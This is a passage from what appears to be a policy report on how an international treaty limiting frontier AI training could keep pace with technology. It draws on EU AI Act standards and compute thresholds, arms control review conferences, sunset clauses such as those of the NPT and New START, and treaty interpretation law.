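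The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, a participant in AI standards work, blames the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee and the lack of international standards to build on. In February 2025, a Commission review of all the drafts had also found problems with their scope and level of detail.

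In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to public consultation, in which national members also vote. If that went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saved time but weakened the consensus that gives a standard much of its authority. Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved.

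The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI and gives late standards as one reason. The duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The rest were still in development that month. Producing this one standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, and quality management changes much more slowly than AI capabilities. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at a fixed compute threshold at the end of those 41 months would be as capable as one that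 needed about 43 times as much compute at the start.

The standards only give developers an easier way to show compliance, so the high-risk duties could legally have applied without them. Lawmakers still decided that applying the duties without standards would cost too much. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to missing standards, since an inspector cannot apply a duty to test without an agreed test. Negotiators could put a rough interim method in an annex and let it apply until the parties approved something better. In the EU, the Commission can similarly write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, but it told the ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

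By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for the general-purpose models that a treaty would probably target. It relies instead on a code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act does contain one number that resembles a treaty limit. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, but in the EU crossing it only triggers extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, which lets it cover highly efficient ones.

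The EU's way of counting computation closes two gaps in the MIRI draft. It counts the cumulative computation for a model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into several runs. The Act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which covers some forms of distillation.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts minor parts of a law without the full legislative process. Under article 97, the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. This works like tacit acceptance, except that two institutions can object instead of the parties. Either institution can extend the period by another three months. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, while the Council needs a qualified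 majority (at least 72% of the states with 65% of the population). Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would drift by only a factor of 1.3 during a three-month objection period, about the same as under the whaling procedure. But the Commission has apparently never used the power. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the law, still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had taken effect.

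Negotiators settled on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023. If efficiency triples each year, as above, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. This conflict may explain some of the Commission's hesitation, and companies also value a stable rule.

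Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no date, so the Commission has room to wait. By contrast, a rule from the 2026 reform, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to adopt certain other delegated acts by 2 August 2027. An AI treaty that delegated its compute threshold would need a similar deadline, or the body in charge could leave an outdated number in place without breaking any rule.

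| Arrangement | Who writes the detail | Type of reference | What a dissatisfied government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standards | A council of 36 states | Moving | File a difference, or join a majority to disapprove |
| Codex standards at the WTO | A commission open to all members of its parent agencies | Moving | Keep stricter rules if it can justify them scientifically |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Fixed, by dated edition | File a formal objection, which the Commission decides |
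| EU compute threshold | The Commission | None; the number is in the law | Help form a qualified majority in the Council |

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Standards bodies attract people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies that will have to follow the rules. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the tech industry dominates Europe's AI standards committees. The European Commission cites a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards.

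Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement. The committee's membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing who said what, and the public cannot read the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness.

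This problem would be worse for an AI treaty, because only a handful of companies have trained frontier models. The standards body, like the ozone treaty's technology panel, could hardly work without industry experts, but it could publish every participant's employer and let government or academic experts make the final decision. The EU also lets public authorities check the finished standards. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and may restrict or withdraw the citation if the Parliament or a member state later objects.

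Standards organisations also claim copyright in their texts and earn money by selling them. When a standard has legal effects, people would have to pay to read the law. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards it has already cited, so drafts and meeting papers remain closed. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem by referring only to standards that are free to read.

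Poorer countries have the least influence on this work. A standard can take years of meetings, and the Commission acknowledges that cost, duration and a lack of specialist skills hold back even the European consumer, environmental and labour groups that it funds. These groups and a small-business association together receive about €4.2 million a year from the Commission for standards work on all subjects. A government with few AI specialists would find it even harder to take part. Codex has had a trust fund since the early 2000s to help developing countries participate, and an AI treaty could copy it. Countries would also need voting rights. CEN and CENELEC's members are European, so a treaty that adopted their standards by moving reference would bind African, Asian and American states to texts on which they had no vote.

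## Do review conferences and expiry dates keep security treaties current?

Governments have mostly relied on three tools to keep arms control treaties current. A review conference brings the parties together, usually every five years, to examine how the treaty is working. A fixed duration ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties extend it. A joint commission of officials from each side can agree on technical changes without another round of ratifications. Arms control treaties rarely leave their details to an outside standards body, because even a rule on how inspectors count warheads can affect a country's security.

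### What a review conference can decide

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five states that had tested one before 1967, and obliges those five to pursue disarmament. Article VIII required one conference, five years after entry into force, to check that the parties were achieving the treaty's purposes. It also let a majority of parties call further conferences at five-year intervals. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause but also requires the review to consider new science and technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same requirement, and its reviews are special sessions of its annual conference.

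None of these clauses lets a review conference change an obligation. A conference can make recommendations, set up working groups and record how the parties understand a term, but a new binding rule requires an amendment. The NPT's amendment clause is one of the hardest to use. A majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 35 seats. The amendment enters into force once the same combination of states has ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. More than thirty governments can therefore each veto a change, and the parties have never amended the treaty.

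By custom, the conference's final document needs consensus too, although it creates no legal obligations.

### Fourteen conferences since 2010

The table covers these three treaties and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines through separate protocols.

| Treaty | Reviews that agreed a final document | Reviews that did not | Main practical results |
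|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 2010 | 2015, 2022, 2026 | A 64-point action plan (2010) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2011, 2016, 2022 | None | Revised reporting forms (2011); a working group on strengthening the treaty (2022) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2013 | 2018, 2023 | Recommendations to the OPCW and the parties |
| CCW | 2011, 2016, 2021, 2026 | None | An expert group on autonomous weapons (2016) and a mandate for it to draft an instrument (2026) |

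The parties agreed on a document at nine of the 14 conferences, and none of the 14 changed a binding obligation. The closest any came to updating a technical annex was in 2011, when the Biological Weapons Convention conference adopted new forms for the reports that governments exchange about their laboratories, according to BWPP, a network that monitors the convention. Governments treat these reports as a political commitment, so the conference could change the forms without amending the convention.

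The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed for reasons that had little to do with outdated rules. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended without a vote or a formal objection because its president saw that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. A major obstacle was a sentence that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and complained that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had disappeared.

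Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not regard it as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The ministry has a point legally, because every duty in the NPT continues whether or not a conference agrees on a text. But repeated failure makes it harder to believe that the parties could agree on anything that did need changing. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes how the parties were still divided six months later. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That is good advice for a chair, but under a consensus rule any government can withhold agreement until its regional dispute is addressed. A dispute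 over Taiwan could make a review of an AI treaty fail in the same way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that parties can still update a treaty after a review fails. Its 2018 review conference ended without an agreed document, but a year later the parties added the Novichok nerve agents through the separate procedure for changing the treaty's list of chemicals. The NPT has no comparable procedure for its parties to use when a review fails.

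### Autonomous weapons, November 2026

The CCW's review conferences have produced more new law than the NPT's, but none since 2001. The first, in 1995, adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, and the protocol entered into force in 1998. The second, in 2001, extended the convention to civil wars. In 2011 the parties failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions.

In 2016 the parties set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they asked the group to agree on a set of elements for an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to a document from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

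Supporters of binding rules hoped to get further at the seventh review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. The Peruvian diplomat chairing the relevant committee had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. At the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, more than three quarters of the convention's 128 parties, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

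Three quarters was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed through the last night of the talks. On Friday afternoon, it called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could define. The proposal then became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text no longer said whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, those words were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome. An AFP story carried by Geo News, *States agree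 to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result is a small step forward. After ten years, the expert group may now draft a whole instrument instead of a set of elements, but the parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and each can veto that decision later.

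The contrast with blinding lasers probably has more to do with the weapons than with procedure. The consensus rule was the same in 1995, but few armed forces had plans for such lasers, whereas several are already using or building weapons with considerable autonomy. Frontier AI is more like autonomous weapons in this respect. A review conference that works by consensus might therefore restrict an AI technique before anyone relies on it, but would struggle to do so afterwards.

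### The NPT's 25-year term

An expiry date puts more pressure on governments than a review does, because they must act to keep the treaty. The NPT originally had a form of fixed term. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under a treaty whose effects they could not foresee. Article X therefore required a conference 25 years after entry into force to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". A decision by a majority of the parties would bind all of them without further ratification.

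The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear-weapon states wanted indefinite extension, and more than 100 governments co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for it, so it had the votes to pass. But a divided vote would have left a resentful minority inside a permanent treaty. States without nuclear weapons used this risk to obtain concessions in return for indefinite extension. They got a stronger review process, with conferences every five years, and a list of disarmament goals that included a treaty by 1996 banning nuclear tests and early talks on ending the production of material for bombs. Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted the package without a vote.

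The nuclear-weapon states got what they wanted from the bargain at once and gave mostly promises in return. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Talks on bomb material have not begun, and the Middle East resolution led to the dispute that made the 2015 review fail. States without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, and the stronger review process was a poor substitute for that threat because it could not impose anything.

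They still had a reason not to refuse. A single extension of 25 years, which article X also allowed, would have ended the treaty in 2020, and its parties might well have failed to agree on a replacement.

The wording of article X also matters for an AI treaty. It did not offer immediate termination, so the parties could bargain hard in 1995 without any risk that the ban on spreading nuclear weapons would lapse when the conference ended.

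### START and New START

The treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons did carry that risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls the first of them, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), perhaps the closest parallel to an agreement limiting AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991. It entered into force in December 1994 for 15 years, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time.

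The United States and Russia never extended START. Both preferred a new treaty, but they had not finished it when START expired on 5 December 2009, and New START did not enter into force until 5 February 2011. The 2002 Moscow Treaty still limited deployed warheads during those 14 months, but it had no inspection system of its own, so neither country could carry out the inspections it had relied on for 15 years.

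New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. In 2020 the Trump administration was seeking a broader agreement that would include China. The treaty had less than three weeks left when President Biden took office, and the two governments completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. They could act so quickly because the treaty already allowed for an extension, so the US Senate did not have to approve it again.

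The United States and Russia used all five years of extension that New START allowed, so any later extension would have required an amendment ratified by both countries. Relations collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States was not complying, though it said it would respect the numerical limits until the treaty ended. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but this was a political promise without inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

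The fixed term forced the two governments to negotiate in 2009 and 2010, and the result was a good treaty. A fixed term could not do the same in 2026, when the deadline arrived at a time of hostility. Governments choose an expiry date years in advance and cannot know what their relations will be like when it comes.

### A commission for technical changes

New START also had a quick procedure for updating its details. The main text set the limits, while a long protocol and its annexes contained definitions, inspection procedures, notifications and methods for destroying missile launchers. Under article XV, amendments to the treaty had to go through the same approval process as the original. But the two countries could agree on changes to the protocol or annexes that did "not affect substantive rights or obligations" through the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of officials from both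 countries due to meet at least twice a year.

Either side could raise a proposal in the commission. If both delegations agreed, they could change the wording without sending the change to the Senate or the Russian parliament. Each side had a veto, so neither could be outvoted. The meetings were confidential, which made it easier to discuss weapons. The commission could also settle how the treaty applied to new types of weapon and handle complaints about compliance.

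The commission could not change the limit of 1,550 warheads, but it was less clear which other changes required an amendment. A change in how inspectors count warheads might look procedural and still reveal more about one country's forces than the other's. The two delegations decided whether each proposal needed an amendment. When the Senate approved the treaty, it protected its own role by requiring the president to consult the leaders of its foreign relations committee on whether a new measure amounted to an amendment.

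A similar commission could suit an AI treaty between the United States and China. The commission could update reporting formats, data centre inspection procedures and the way inspectors identify new chips, while any change to the compute cap would go back to the two governments. The conversion rate between 8-bit and 16-bit operations would be hard to classify here too, so the drafters would need to list the items the commission may change.

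But New START's commission could act only if both the United States and Russia took part, whereas a large conference can vote without one of the powers. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off a session planned for Cairo in late November 2022, and the two sides never rescheduled it. Technical updates to the treaty therefore stopped more than four years before it expired. On-site inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed.

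### Arguments for and against an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a treaty or rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. A limit that expires is easier to accept than a permanent one, as it was for Italy and West Germany in the 1960s. A government unsure whether AI is dangerous, or whether its rival will cheat, might accept a cap for five years but not for ever. The deadline also prompts leaders to consider the treaty, which they have little reason to do if it continues by default.

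The weakness is that the limits disappear if the talks fail, so the state that dislikes them most has only to wait. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, restricted the size and guns of future warships. Any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

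Building a battleship took years, so other navies had time to respond, but a training run takes months, and a developer could have everything ready on the day the cap expired. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal would spend the remaining time preparing, so the agreement might need extra restrictions on preparation, which would be hard to enforce. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's illustrative model, each side's stock would grow about a thousandfold (2^10) over a five-year pause. Even a much smaller increase would make the first weeks after expiry very dangerous. Finke adds that a known end date lets companies and other interested groups concentrate their lobbying around it.

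The effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Under New START the limits ended, which favoured whichever side wanted to be free of them. The NPT parties could only choose how long the treaty would continue. A treaty could also keep its limits in force until the parties vote to end them, but then the date would no longer force anyone to negotiate and the clause would work more like a scheduled review.

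### Ending conditions for an AI agreement

Finke's paper, published in July 2026, compares several ways of deciding when to loosen or end an AI agreement. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a cap on training compute like MIRI's, that a few other countries might still develop frontier AI, and that the parties cannot physically stop one another's training runs. The cap would rise one step each time the parties met a "relaxation condition", until it no longer restricted anything.

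Finke rates each type of condition on four qualities. Accuracy means the condition is met when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it. Verifiability means the parties can tell whether it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a state is free to leave if it changes its mind, and precedent is how well the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
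|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agreement has no planned end) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
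| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, made without a scoring method, and the paper contradicts itself on the precedent for having no planned end, which the text rates as low. The reasons are more useful than the grades. An expiry date is easy to verify but isn't tied to whether AI has become safer. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could manipulate a condition based on incidents by deliberately causing one. A period without incidents would also prove little, because the cap would have kept the most dangerous models from being built. If the cap could rise only after a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

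Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, comes closest to measuring the risk itself, but it is difficult to turn into a test. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and feel that the council had taken the decision away from them. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. For example, the list might require that professional testers try and fail to make a highly capable model produce harmful output. Finke does not think any one such result would be enough, and does not recommend any of these tests.

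Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Nobody can yet write accurate conditions, so Finke recommends a short agreement during which a new organisation would work them out. They would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. After five years, the parties would accept the organisation's proposal, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke compares this with the 1985 ozone convention, which committed governments to research before they agreed on limits, but the AI agreement would impose limits from the start.

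A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outside country began building one, the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead. Such clauses can go wrong. North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause in 2003, and many states still do not accept that it has left. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. Finke would omit the clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

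The recommended agreement has the same problem as New START when its term ends. A state that wanted no limits could reject the organisation's conditions and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the next phase. This would help prevent small states from blocking it, but not the United States or China, since both would have to be in the subset.

The paper also treats the future of the cap almost entirely as a question of when to raise it. Finke accepts that better algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap, but proposes no procedure for lowering it. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after five years, match one that needed about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, more than double the 10^26 that the largest runs have probably passed. The parties would then be debating when it was safe to relax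 a limit that no longer blocked the models it was meant to prevent. Even with the three-year reviews in MIRI's draft, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of 27 between meetings.

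## Can a treaty's meaning change without an amendment?

The parties to a treaty can use a review conference to agree on what the words of an obligation mean, but not to rewrite the obligation. If they agree that a term covers a new technology, the treaty can apply to that technology without an amendment, and governments don't have to ratify anything.

### What counts as agreement

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention sets out the basic rule for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under paragraph 3(a), the interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. Paragraph 3(b) adds subsequent practice, which is conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on its meaning. Neither a later agreement nor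 subsequent practice automatically settles how the treaty should be interpreted.

The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, adopted 13 conclusions on how these provisions work, and the UN General Assembly welcomed them. The conclusions do not bind states, but lawyers on both sides of a dispute would probably start from them.

Votes, official statements, national laws and court rulings can count as practice. The conduct of companies does not, although it may help in assessing what governments have done. Government conduct counts only if it reflects a view of what the treaty requires. For example, many countries give people who do not qualify as refugees much the same protection as refugees. They do not think the refugee convention obliges them to, so this practice does not widen the convention. Likewise, a government that restricted run-time computation purely as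 domestic policy would not be interpreting a treaty cap on training.

The parties must share the understanding and know that they share it, but they need not all act on it. Silence can count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". In 1962 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that Thailand had accepted a border by not reacting when France openly asserted sovereignty over the disputed area. A WTO ruling suggests that a state may have to speak up if it learned of a practice through a formal notice or at a meeting that discussed it. States are not normally expected to answer each other's court judgments or parliamentary debates. Silence about an expert body's opinion does not imply consent either, so an AI treaty's scientific panel could not widen a definition just by publishing a report that nobody contradicted.

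Clear, specific and repeated practice carries more weight, but a single act can be enough if it shows the parties agree. A decision by a conference of the parties counts to the extent that it expresses real agreement on what the treaty means, whatever procedure the conference used. Many such decisions only give governments options for carrying out a duty.

Some interpretations go much further than others. The ozone treaty restricts trade with states that have not accepted the controls on a chemical. Two separate amendments dealt with HCFCs, and it was unclear whether a state had to accept both. In 2003 the parties decided that it did, and gave developing countries until 2016. A state could therefore lose trade because of a decision that did not change the treaty's text. The settlement that finally brought the Basel Ban into force was also an interpretation, in which the parties agreed which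 total "three-fourths" referred to.

### Where interpretation ends

The International Law Commission presumes that when parties agree on how to read a treaty, they mean to interpret it, not amend it. When states negotiated the Vienna Convention, they voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have let the parties' later practice modify a treaty. International courts have mostly avoided finding that practice has modified a treaty, but they give the parties wide latitude in interpretation and sometimes accept a reading that goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The presumption therefore makes an informal amendment harder to prove, but it also helps parties defend a bold interpretation.

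The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allowed the death penalty, but by 2010 all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and states were consistently observing a moratorium. In an unusually far-reaching judgment that year, the European Court of Human Rights found this "strongly indicative" that the states had amended the convention.

WTO judges have been stricter, holding that an agreement on how to apply a treaty cannot extend an obligation that is due to expire. On that view, the parties to an AI treaty could not use interpretation to extend a compute cap past its sunset date. But a European treaty body did something fairly similar when it read a duty to cut sulphur emissions by 1993 as a duty to keep them down afterwards, so it is not settled how far interpretation can go.

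### Namibia, 1971

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires important Security Council decisions to have the "concurring votes of the permanent members". On an ordinary reading, a state that abstains has not concurred. In 1970 the Council asked the ICJ for an opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa objected that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained.

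The ICJ rejected the objection because the Council's presidents and members had, over a long period, consistently treated a permanent member's voluntary abstention as not blocking a decision, and UN members had generally accepted this. Under the test this ruling supplies, a practice must be long and uniform, and the states whose rights it affects, in particular, must follow it. The permanent members could easily accept the practice because each could still block a decision by voting against it.

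Some lawyers think the ICJ accepted, without saying so, that practice had modified the Charter. The International Law Commission warns against drawing a general rule from the case, because the Charter is the founding treaty of an organisation.

### Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, 2009

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate it for "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, which would exclude boats carrying tourists. The ICJ held that the word now included services such as passenger transport.

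The judges presumed that the parties had expected the term's meaning to evolve if the term was generic and the treaty was meant to last for a very long time. This approach, called evolutionary interpretation, does not require any later agreement. Judge Leonid Skotnikov disagreed with that reasoning but reached the same result from the parties' later practice, because tourist boats had used the river for at least a decade without a protest from Nicaragua.

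Courts are more likely to keep the original meaning of a specific term, such as a river's "main channel" or a place name. But the tribunal in the arbitration over the Iron Rhine, a railway between Belgium and Germany that crosses the Netherlands, let the meaning of even fairly technical rules evolve, because otherwise the arrangement would have stopped working as railways changed. The same argument might apply to a technical annex to an AI treaty.

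### Whaling in the Antarctic, 2014

The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia argued that Japan could issue such permits only if non-lethal methods were unavailable, and cited International Whaling Commission resolutions and guidelines as subsequent agreement and practice. Japan replied that these were only recommendations, and that it had not supported some of them.

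In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice rejected Australia's argument for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, including Japan, so they could not show that the parties agreed. Others had passed by consensus, but they only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible. A resolution can therefore establish what a treaty means only if the parties agreed to it, including the party it is used against, and if it contains the rule its supporters claim.

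Resolutions that fail this test can still matter. The *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* treats resolutions as part of the members' practice when all members sit in the body that passes them, so the resolutions may help in interpreting the treaty. The International Court of Justice also held that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and should give "due regard" to its recommendations. Japan lost the case partly because it had done little to analyse whether it could use non-lethal methods.

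### Biological and chemical weapons

Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention regularly adopt "additional understandings and agreements" by consensus. In 1991 the parties specified that the treaty covers agents that harm plants and animals as well as humans. In 1996 they reaffirmed that it applies to developments in genetic engineering and genome research. Both readings fit the convention's text, which bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" unless they have a peaceful justification.

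The 1996 conference was bolder when it declared that any use of biological weapons would violate article I, which mentions only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining them. But nobody can use a weapon without first having it, so the parties had a good argument and did not need an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, if their types and quantities suit that purpose. Some governments feared that this exception could cover chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the aerosol that Russian forces used to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, when more than 100 hostages died. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) closes this gap by interpretation. It relies on a finding by the treaty's scientific board that such aerosols can have a very low safety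 margin, because they spread unevenly, people react differently and the chemicals have to work quickly. The parties therefore decided that using them is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

The decision covers only the use of aerosols in law enforcement. It relies on current science, so the board must keep the subject under review. It requires no ratification and has no waiting period.

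Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reports that the United States, Australia, Switzerland and 49 other countries sponsored the draft decision. Switzerland regretted that consensus seemed impossible and requested a roll-call vote, according to a statement published by the OPCW (2022). The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, so 44% of the 193 members counted by the OPCW (2021) supported the decision and 65 members took no part.

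Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said it contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned, TASS reported. He put the number of such substances at about 10,000 and noted their use in farming and medicine. The point about farming and medicine is weak because the decision does not affect other permitted purposes. But a police force would still need to know which chemicals it may not spray.

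Under the whaling test, this vote cannot show an agreement that includes Russia. The decision's supporters can also argue that the vote is the practice of an international organisation, because the conference is one of its organs. The International Law Commission accepts that such practice may contribute to the meaning of an organisation's founding treaty. The Namibia opinion relied partly on such practice, but that practice was long-standing and generally accepted, whereas this was one contested vote. The decision makes it harder for a government to defend such weapons, but its legal force against the states that rejected it is doubtful.

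### Would a limit on "training" cover computation at run time?

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer then spends 10^25 FLOP running thousands of copies of a permitted model on one problem for several weeks. Some parties argue that the cap applies, because the extra computation produces the same dangerous capability as a larger model would.

The ordinary meaning of "training" weighs against reading the term to cover running a finished model. The definition in MIRI's draft is a bigger obstacle, because it requires a change to the model's parameters, and running a finished model does not change them. A model that kept adjusting its parameters as it worked would fall within the definition. An interpreter has little room to let a term evolve when the treaty defines it so precisely.

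If the treaty doesn't define "training", a state could use the "comercio" argument to read the word broadly. "Training" is a fairly generic word, and if the treaty had no end date, its parties could have expected AI methods to change. But negotiators already know that computation at run time can improve a model's answers. If they mentioned only training, a state that opposed the broad reading could argue that they had left out run time on purpose.

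The parties could also build up a practice, as the Security Council did with abstentions. The United States and China might both count large run-time jobs in their reports to the treaty body and refuse permission for those above the cap, while the other parties accepted this. That would be strong evidence that the parties read the treaty as covering such jobs, but the practice on abstentions had about 25 years to develop before the ICJ ruled on it, which is longer than an AI treaty could wait.

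A conference decision would be quicker, but under the whaling test a majority could not impose its reading on the United States or China if either voted against it. In principle even a small party could prevent agreement by objecting, although the European Court of Human Rights once found "practically universal agreement" despite two possible exceptions. The wording would also have to be explicit, because a resolution asking governments to "take account of" run-time computation would create at most a duty to consider it.

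The broad reading would therefore probably fail under MIRI's wording unless all the parties supported it, and even then a court might call it an amendment. Different drafting would improve its chances.

| Drafting choice | Makes the broad reading easier | Makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| The regulated activity | "Creating or increasing dangerous capabilities, by whatever method" | "Training", defined as changing a model's parameters |
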